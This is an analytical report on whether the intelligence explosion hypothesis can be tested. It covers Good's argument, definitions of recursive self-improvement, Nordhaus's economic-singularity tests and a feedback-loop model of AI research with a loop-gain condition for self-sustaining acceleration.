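# Whether an intelligence explosion can be tested, and what follows if none occurs

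## What an intelligence explosion is and why people expect one

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway acceleration in the development of artificial intelligence. AI systems take over AI research, their successors do it better, and progress speeds up until years of it take months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes it in these terms, and this report uses the phrase in the same sense. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, companies where an intelligence explosion might well begin.

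The "singularity hypothesis" is an older name for the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than humans. For decades it was mostly a topic for philosophers and futurists. By 2026 AI systems were doing a measurable share of the work at the companies that build them, so parts of this speculative argument can now be quantified.

### Good's argument and the step that does not follow

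The argument comes from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and expected machines to design all the later ones. The famous passage, which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes in full, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. From there the reasoning takes three steps:

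1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design machines better than any that people could design, itself included.
3. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and so can their successors.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but the three steps don't justify that certainty. They lead to a sequence of better and better machines, but they don't establish how long each one takes to arrive.

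Suppose that every machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself. If each redesign takes a year, capability doubles every year, which is rapid, but the growth rate stays constant. If each redesign takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months and so on), infinitely many redesigns fit inside two years, and capability goes to infinity at a finite date. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it is the strict mathematical version of an intelligence explosion. If the easy improvements are made first, each redesign may instead take twice as long as the last. The doublings then arrive after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years, and capability grows roughly in a straight line. All three cases are consistent with Good's premises, so machines that can design better machines will not necessarily improve at an ever faster rate.

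Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Once AI can build better AI, there is a feedback loop, but it may not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if the loop has to wait for an input AI cannot supply. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* therefore distinguishes the loop from an explosion, which happens only if the loop makes progress very fast.

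A second, less discussed weakness in the argument is that Good compared the machine with any single person, but thousands of people, drawing on a scientific literature, design a modern AI system. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a similar objection, that no human working alone has ever created something superior to a human, so no AI working alone will create something superior to itself.

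The usual answer is that software copies. Only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today, and GovAI reckons that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, since AI systems can run in parallel. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a rough reason why the hardware would be there: training a model takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so a company that can afford to train an automated researcher can also afford to run a great many of them. (The ratio depends heavily on how long the copies run and on what, so it is good for an order of magnitude at most.)

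The copying argument also lowers the level of ability required for an intelligence explosion. Good's version required a machine better than everyone at every intellectual task. In the modern version, enough copies of a system about as good as a human researcher at AI research would be enough. This is why people who expect an explosion soon talk much more about automating research and development than about ultraintelligence.

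Many specialists take the idea seriously but aren't sure of it. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% gave at least even odds to a version in which AI automates most research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks runaway progress is possible, but that AI is more likely to speed up AI research gradually as it becomes more useful for it.

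### How an AI model comes into being

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. In pretraining, developers start with random numbers, feed in batches of text, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch so that the word that actually comes next becomes more probable. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored well.

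The quality of a trained AI model depends on three things: the amount of computation, or "compute", used in training; the data (text, code and practice tasks); and the algorithms, which include everything from the layout of the network to the rule for adjusting its numbers. People improve the algorithms largely by trial and error. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next).

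A handful of terms for measuring all this recur in every later argument.

**Pretraining loss** measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per word, and a probability of one quarter would give a loss of two bits.

**Scaling laws** describe how a model's loss falls as developers increase compute and data together. The loss falls smoothly and predictably, but with diminishing returns. For example, if the part of the loss that scaling can remove is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute reduces that part by only about 11%.

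**Algorithmic efficiency** is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, efficiency grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year on average. The estimate covers only text prediction, and they note that a fuller account would look at what models can do with their training and whether the gains differ between small and large models.

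**Compute** has three uses, which are easy to confuse because the same chips can often serve all three. *Training compute* produces a model that people will use. *Experimental compute* is used for trial runs that test research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. *Inference compute* runs trained models, for instance when a company has thousands of copies writing code.

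**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models from different years can be compared even when no one test suits them all. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. A high score does not mean that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it sets for employees.

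Researchers use experimental compute to find better algorithms. These raise algorithmic efficiency, so the same training compute yields a more capable model. Inference compute then runs that model alongside the researchers or in their place, and the loop repeats. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how well every step works, and one weak step can be enough to prevent it.

### How much of the research AI already does

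The last link, in which models contribute to AI research, has developed rather quickly. GovAI reports that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic reported this figure itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as one of several indicators meant to show outsiders how fast development is going.

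In *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 explains that the 26% counts work that "AI leads", meaning that people give high-level instructions and supervise while Claude, Anthropic's model, does most of the work. More than 90% of the measured work had reached at least the lower grade of "AI collaborates", and none had reached full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks with some independence, were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time.

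Anthropic's code shows the same change over a longer period. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure because they measure quantity, not quality.

In April 2026, in one example of AI-led research, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week. The agents scored 97% after 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and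 the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. In Anthropic's view, Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but is still much worse than them at choosing goals.

None of these figures measures acceleration. If AI finished 26% of a project instantly and the rest followed at its old pace, one stage after another, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. Human work can also become the constraint. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents across the company were working six hours for every employee hour, and that reading what their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Some estimates measure speed directly. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps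 News, 2026) includes a finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but such estimates need scrutiny beyond the headline figure.

People who agree on how much work AI does still disagree about what it means. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the early stages of Good's loop and others who see people adopting ordinary tools, much as they moved from paper to digital spreadsheets. Measuring the share of work that AI does cannot settle the disagreement, because both groups expect that share to rise.

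### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Much of the public argument uses another phrase, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it in the 2000s while extending Good's argument. Everyone who uses it means some kind of feedback in which models' capabilities help to make better models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that some people apply the phrase to any such feedback, some only to fully autonomous development, and some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

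Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ so much that people can seem to disagree when they are only using the term differently. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and writes "We are not there yet". *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of it in today's systems. Both can be right, because the loosest definition would cover almost any technology that has ever helped to improve itself, while the strictest covers nothing that exists. Salvaggio points out that even the word "self" is ambiguous, since Claude writes code that a company uses to train a different model, rather than rewriting itself.

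Full automation is also different from runaway growth, although people often treat one as proof of the other. A laboratory with no human researchers could still make slower progress each year if its problems got harder fast enough, and AI could greatly speed up a laboratory that still relied on people.

Cunningham and colleagues gave up on RSI as a technical term for this reason and asked instead about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. This notion is more useful, and neither it nor an intelligence explosion implies the other. Progress could sustain its own acceleration but speed up too gradually to count as an explosion. Companies could also compress years of progress into months by adding more and more chips, and the acceleration could stop when they stopped adding them. Cunningham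 and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, the singularity described above. In this report, the phrase has the weaker and more practical meaning of years of progress compressed into months or less. "Recursive self-improvement" means only feedback in the loose sense, with its strength stated wherever it matters.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast an intelligence explosion would be, so any estimate of its pace has to come from evidence. Is the hypothesis precise enough for an observation to count against it, or can its supporters respond to every slow year by postponing the date? If it can be tested, what might stop the loop? Research might get harder faster than AI gets better at it, or chips or data might run short. If something does stop the loop, what should researchers work on, and how much computing will the world still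 want?

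## Stating the hypothesis so that observation could refute it

Critics complain that nobody can test the intelligence explosion hypothesis. The three steps of Good's argument contain no date, so a believer can always say that the explosion has not happened yet. The predicted growth is also in intelligence, which has no agreed unit. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the problem of units in a list of objections that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises. This problem is more serious than the missing date, because a date is no help if nobody can tell whether the event has happened.

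Some versions are easier to refute. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about one with a condition (AI does "nearly all" research and development), a size (a tenfold speedup in technological progress) and a time limit (five years). But this version claims only that the feedback loop "could" have this effect, so no failure would refute it, and technological progress, like intelligence, has no unit of measurement.

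The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is false. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he says that anyone stating it completely has to name a quantity, claim that its growth accelerates, and claim that the acceleration leads to a radical break in human history.

### What is supposed to grow

Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that this concept makes sense, but asks what it could mean to claim, for instance, that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. That figure is two to the power of 25, which is how much computing power grows if it doubles every two years for fifty years, so the claim treats computing power as intelligence.

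In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on formal theories of intelligence, calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for intelligence that rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. Walsh illustrates the difference by noting that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

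Hutter then asks who would notice an intelligence explosion in a society of simulated minds running on ever-faster computers. If everything in the simulation speeds up uniformly, the inhabitants notice no change, because their clocks and conversations speed up along with their thoughts. People outside see frantic activity until their recording equipment can no longer keep up. Even a complete record might not help them, since information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise. This leaves open whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

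This matters less than it seems to when the claim is about research. If a laboratory's researchers were no smarter than today's but thought a hundred times as fast, they would do ten years of thinking in about five weeks, though their experiments might take as long as ever. People who could not follow their reasoning could still measure how quickly they got results, by choosing in advance problems whose answers they know how to check.

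Timing results still requires a sensible scale. If a quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, its yearly gains are growing, but its logarithm to base two goes 0, 1, 2, 3, which is steady. If a benchmark score behaves like the logarithm, an accelerating process will look like a straight line, and another scoring rule could make a steady process look explosive. Recording x/(1+x) instead of x even keeps the recorded value from exceeding one as x goes to infinity. So there is no fact about whether "intelligence" is accelerating until somebody fixes the scale, and the scale of an index like the ECI is partly a matter of convention.

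Algorithmic efficiency is a better choice here because it compares amounts of computation, which don't require an invented scale. However, it only compares ways of reaching a level of performance that earlier models have already achieved, so it leaves out new abilities.

### How fast, and for how long

"Accelerating growth" is ambiguous as well. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since every year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate stays the same. Thorstad points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most authors therefore assume something faster than exponential growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18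 months.

The acceleration also has to last long enough to produce the predicted break in history, and some authors set a very high threshold for that. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. To reach that level, the growth would have to continue across a range that nobody knows how to measure.

One testable claim is that five years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithmic efficiency will take only six months. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 100-fold over five years. If the claim is true, the compute needed to match a given model will fall about a hundredfold in six months. The records of a few companies would show whether this happened.

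The same label covers at least four different claims, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary speed-up | Once AI does most AI research, algorithmic efficiency grows several times faster than before, for a while | AI does nearly all the research, and efficiency still grows at about its old rate |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | With the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before | With those inputs fixed, doublings take as long as before, or longer |
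| Finite-time singularity | Doubling times shrink so quickly that capability passes every limit before some date | The date passes, or the doubling times stop shrinking |
| Acceleration of the whole economy | World output grows by something like 30% a year instead of about 3% | AI can do most jobs, and years later output still grows at about its old rate |

Even a temporary speed-up would be an intelligence explosion if it squeezed years of progress into months before dying away. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, which can be written as a short equation. The 30% figure for the economy comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, in which Davidson (2021) asks whether growth in world output will exceed that rate by 2100. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years.

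The finite-time singularity differs from the other forms of the hypothesis in that no amount of data could establish it. Growth can accelerate for ever without capability becoming infinite on any date. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, progress keeps speeding up, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is always finite. In the singular case, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If both histories start with a doubling that takes a year, they are only two and a half months apart after four doublings. Better measurement would eventually distinguish these two histories, but a curve that follows the singular path up to the latest observation and then levels off will always fit the data just as well.

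The claim can be proved wrong, though, because it includes a date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth gave the world an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad uses this as a warning, because population growth had been accelerating, with the total rising from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then slowed. The projection he cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Hutter adds that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. It is therefore more useful to measure whether doubling times are shrinking and how long they keep shrinking.

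### Why the claim needs an "if"

An unconditional prediction that an intelligence explosion will happen is hard to test, because it can turn out wrong for irrelevant reasons. The testable form is a conditional prediction that doubling times will shrink if AI does nearly all AI research and outside inputs stay fixed.

Requiring that AI does the research fixes the point at which the test begins. The writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. By 2023 his timing had proved wrong, but his prediction of what would follow remained untested. A person can be badly wrong about when AI will take over research and still be right about the consequences, or the reverse.

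Fixing the outside inputs guards against a different mistake, which is crediting self-improvement with acceleration that those inputs caused. If a company's models improve faster every year while its stock of chips triples every year, the chips may explain all of the acceleration. Since no company is likely to stop buying chips for an experiment, researchers have to estimate how much each input contributes, or hold inputs fixed in smaller trials.

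The conditional form also means that the hypothesis isn't refuted if people prevent an explosion. If governments ban automated AI research, or the companies agree to go slowly, the "if" part is false. Chalmers's classification, which Hutter adopts, distinguishes structural obstacles from manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles include limits to intelligence, diminishing returns, and local maxima (designs that every small change makes worse). If one of these stops the loop, the hypothesis is false. Manifestation obstacles include disasters, active prevention and disinclination, and these only keep the hypothesis from being tested. Hutter and Chalmers both think disinclination is the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, though Hutter doesn't think disinclination very likely to do so.

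This opens a loophole, since a determined believer could blame almost any disappointment on regulation or caution. The remedy is to specify in advance which events would suspend the test. A ban that removes a known amount of computing from automated research is a good reason to suspend it, but a general mood of caution is not. A chip shortage doesn't justify suspending the test of self-sustaining acceleration either. That claim was that progress would keep speeding up without more chips, so it is wrong if progress stalls for lack of them.

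### Nordhaus's tests

The most thorough test so far concerns the whole economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) asked whether rapid progress in information technology would push growth past a boundary after which it rises ever faster. He modeled how that could happen, worked out which statistics would change if it were happening, and checked them.

The model has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly or not at all. The other is "information capital" (computers, software and so on), which becomes more productive at a steady rate. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital can replace labour.

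- Below one, the economy needs people to go with the computers. Spending on computers shrinks as a share of the total, and growth in output per person tends to zero.
- At exactly one, growth settles down to a constant rate.
- Above one, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more of it that its share of their costs rises towards 100%. Labour stops being a constraint.

In the last case output becomes roughly proportional to capital, and the economy invests part of its output in more capital. The growth rate of output is then approximately

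h + s × (Y/K)

where h is the rate at which capital's productivity improves, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Because Y/K itself keeps growing at the rate h, the growth rate rises without limit. It takes a while. With capital improving by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth in Nordhaus's simulation goes off the chart after about 70 years. Output is still finite on every date (the doubling times eventually shrink like a half, a third, a quarter), so this "singularity" is not the finite-time kind, and Nordhaus simply draws the line at growth of 20% a year.

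Nordhaus first circulated the argument in 2015, and the data in the working paper stop at about that time. Two later sources help update it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, has US figures up to the third quarter of 2026.

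| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Too close to one to tell: ambiguous | Stanford Digital Economy Lab drops the test because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Rising productivity growth | Growth in output not explained by extra labour or capital peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14: negative | Output per hour grew 2.3% a year from late 2019 to late 2026, against 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947 |
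| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000: positive | Labour's share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Capital stock growing faster than output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960: negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising slowly: positive | Information-processing equipment is back to its share of the early 2000s; the share of software and research is still rising |
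| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | No broad acceleration in the industries that use information technology: negative | Dropped, because it is hard to measure |

The two positive results imply very distant dates. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the trend Nordhaus measured, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. The record low in labour's share changes this estimate little. If capital receives everything that labour does not, its share is now 47.3%, and at Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year it would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

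Optimists see a change in productivity. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noticed that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". He may be right, but growth of 2.3% a year is a return to the postwar average after a weak decade, and an explosion would require much faster growth. Single quarters are too noisy to be very useful. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for that quarter, an annualised 3.6%. Five weeks later the Bureau had revised it to 4.9%, the highest since 2020, although productivity over the whole year had risen by just 2.4%.

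The Stanford lab uses a more formal test of what counts as unusual. It fits a trend to each indicator using data up to 2019, simulates the range of values expected afterwards, and counts a value as mild evidence of transformation from the 80th percentile and strong evidence from the 95th. In July 2026 two of its twelve indicators were strong, four were mild and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators at or above the 80th percentile is more than the two or three expected by chance, but the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can reach the top category just by continuing to rise as it always has. Both strong indicators (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets) fit that description. I would read them as old trends continuing rather than signs of a new acceleration.

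The capital-output test shows how hard it can be to commit to a prediction. Nordhaus measures capital in efficiency units, so a computer twice as good counts as two, and expects capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford lab thinks capital may accumulate early on, but that each unit would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. Until someone commits to one model and one way of counting, a falling ratio doesn't refute the hypothesis.

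The negative results do not rule out every path to explosive growth. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that Nordhaus's model is far from the only possible one, and that growth accelerates in it even though the rate of innovation never changes. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, complained that the tests rely on fairly few, short-term data and a rather opinionated model. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a worked example of another path, in which production generates data, data make capital more productive, and more capital means more production. Accumulating either data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but together they can make output unbounded in finite time. This result doesn't need capital and labour to be easy substitutes in Nordhaus's sense, so an economy could fail his elasticity test and still be on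 that path.

The tests also concern a different mechanism from AI research speeding itself up. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish automating production, which lets machines replicate themselves, from automating research, which lets them improve themselves. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share, and this is the kind of automation Nordhaus models. His results are decent evidence that the US economy was not accelerating towards a singularity when he looked, but they are very little evidence about whether AI research can speed itself up. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories might not show in any of the six statistics until its products had spread.

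*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) proposes a test of the economic question that has a time limit. It distinguishes capital that gets cheaper from capital that gets more capable per dollar, and finds that every earlier wave of technology, from electrification to the internet, worked by making capital cheaper. If AI made new capital just 1% more productive each year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. The national accounts would then show an upward curve that is absent from 75 years of postwar data. The test should therefore give an answer within 13 years of AI's large-scale deployment, after which the lack of a curve could no longer be explained by saying that it is too early.

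### Sixty years without an explosion

A blunter argument, which needs no model, is that no explosion has occurred since Good published in 1965. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts "exactly zero instances" in sixty years. He argues that experiments in self-improvement have given modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people devised every major architectural advance of 2023–25. Believers often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. El Louadi answers that after six decades we should at least lower our estimate of the probability of an explosion.

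El Louadi is right that a hypothesis becomes less likely when something it leads us to expect doesn't appear. But not every version of this hypothesis leads us to expect an explosion by 2025. One version claims that an explosion follows within five years once AI does nearly all AI research. Between 1965 and 2025 AI never did nearly all of it, so the probability of seeing no explosion was close to one if the claim is true, and also close to one if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is about one, so sixty years without an explosion leave the odds roughly where they were. Those years do count heavily against the view that the computers of the 1980s, or the language models of 2023, were already good enough to set off an explosion.

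El Louadi anticipates the reply that AI had not yet crossed the necessary threshold, and objects that scaling laws have been smooth over more than six orders of magnitude. I don't think this works, because scaling laws relate a model's loss to the compute and data used to train it, and they can stay smooth while better algorithms arrive faster and faster and shift the whole curve. The accompanying chart doesn't support the objection either. El Louadi did not measure its "observed" losses but calculated them from the growth in training compute, using an assumed power law, so the curve would have been smooth whatever had happened in the laboratories.

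The paper's other evidence is that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The rise in spending is a better point, but it bears on whether research is getting harder, a question one can ask without waiting for an explosion.

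Still, anyone who replies that the condition had not been met has to say what would meet it, and accept the result when it is met. The five years have not begun under the survey's wording of "nearly all", because AI led only about a quarter of the work at Anthropic in August 2026. If the share passes 90% across the leading companies and stays there for five years, with nobody holding the research back, and algorithmic efficiency is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, the hypothesis in that form would be false.

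## The feedback loop and the condition for runaway growth

Suppose a company stops hiring and buying chips, and has its AI work on improving AI algorithms. Better AI speeds up the research, but further improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Economists already have an equation for how research gets harder, and it needs only one addition to account for the AI.

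### Research without AI

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain how new ideas produce economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive researchers are. The two exponents do most of the work:

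- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below one, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed team would keep up the same percentage growth for ever.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the gain as a proportion of the efficiency already reached:

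g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.6 and the team stays the same size, the growth rate falls by about a third every time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes about 50% longer than the one before. The growth rate stays steady only if the team keeps growing. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has likewise needed an ever larger research effort.

### Adding the arrow from capability back to research

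Cunningham and colleagues draw their model as a diagram of arrows. Each arrow runs from an input to an output it helps produce. The arrow's strength is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output caused by a 1% change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. Jones's equation has an arrow from efficiency to its own improvement, with a strength of 1 − β. If β is 0.6, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of improvement by only 0.4%. Because this is less than 1%, the growth rate falls.

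AI adds a longer path. Higher efficiency makes a model more capable for the same training compute, and a more capable model helps to find the next improvement. To get the strength of a path, one multiplies the strengths of its arrows. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and let a be the percentage rise in the speed of improvement from 1% more capability. The path then has a strength of a × c, and adding it to the old arrow gives the *total elasticity*:

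E = (1 − β) + a × c

Suppose β = 0.6 and c = 0.5. If a is 0.6, the new path adds 0.3 and the total elasticity is 0.7. If AI becomes twice as useful to research, so that a is 1.2, the total rises to 1. If AI is three times as useful as in the first case, so that a is 1.8, the total is 1.3.

### Below one, at one and above one

If the total elasticity E stays constant as efficiency A grows, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^E and the growth rate is proportional to A^(E−1). When E is below one, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and the acceleration fades. When E is exactly one, growth is exponential. When E is above one, the growth rate rises with efficiency, and the acceleration sustains itself.

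Small differences in the total elasticity have large effects. Let efficiency start with a growth rate of 1 a year. Since growth compounds continuously, this means multiplying by about 2.7 each year, close to the 2.5-fold historical average. The three cases then look like this when efficiency has risen a thousandfold:

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain | Time taken to get there | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
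|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.13 a year | 23 years | 23% longer |
| 1 | 1 a year | 6.9 years | The same |
| 1.3 | 7.9 a year | 2.9 years | 19% shorter |

With a total elasticity of 1.3, efficiency doubles about once a month by the time it has risen a thousandfold. The formula reaches infinity after 1/(1.3 − 1), or 3.3 years, so all growth beyond the first thousandfold happens in the last five months.

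A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain its own acceleration, and so fizzles out, can still speed up progress considerably. Without any help from AI, the total elasticity in this example would be 0.4, and a fixed team would take more than a century to achieve the same thousandfold gain. The loop would cut that to 23 years.

Fast progress is also poor evidence about which case applies. A company that doubles its research staff raises its growth rate at once but doesn't change the total elasticity. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes from a similar model that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research amplifies itself. A large human effort can produce fast growth even when the loop is weak, and a loop that has just become strong enough amplifies so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

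### Turning the condition into three measurable factors

The number a is hard to estimate because it covers two things: how much a better model adds to a company's research, and how much extra research speeds up discovery. Cunningham and colleagues separate them by combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, *research effort*, which takes the place of L in Jones's equation. If 1% more capability adds r% to research effort, and 1% more effort speeds up discovery by λ%, then a = λ × r. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

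(1 − β) + λ × r × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × r × c > 1

The left-hand side is the *loop gain*. It passes one exactly when the total elasticity does, and estimating its three factors requires different kinds of evidence.

The return to research (λ/β) is the ratio of how much extra effort helps (λ) to how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). Estimating it doesn't require knowing λ and β separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the effect of growing effort (λ times its growth rate) must exactly offset the effect of harder problems (β times the growth rate of efficiency). The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This shortcut doesn't work when growth is no longer steady, which is when people would most want to use it.

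**The response of research effort to capability (r)** is the hardest factor to measure because it depends on how much better models can contribute to real research. Spending data can help estimate it. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. So if running AI researchers takes 10% of the budget, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to research effort. Estimating r also requires converting a gain in model quality into an equivalent number of extra AI workers.

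**The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency (c)** is the best-measured factor, because doubling efficiency should improve a model about as much as doubling its training compute, and researchers have studied the effect of compute for years. The comparison fails if some algorithmic improvements work much better in large models than in small ones.

If λ is also 0.6 in the example above, the return to research is 1. With c at 0.5, the loop gain is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 when r is 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

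The loop gain doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose we replace the capability score with its square. A 1% rise in the old score is then a rise of about 2% in the new one, so c doubles, r halves, and the loop gain is unchanged. People who disagree about how to measure intelligence can therefore still agree on whether algorithmic efficiency will accelerate. They may still disagree on whether capability itself is accelerating, because that depends on the scale.

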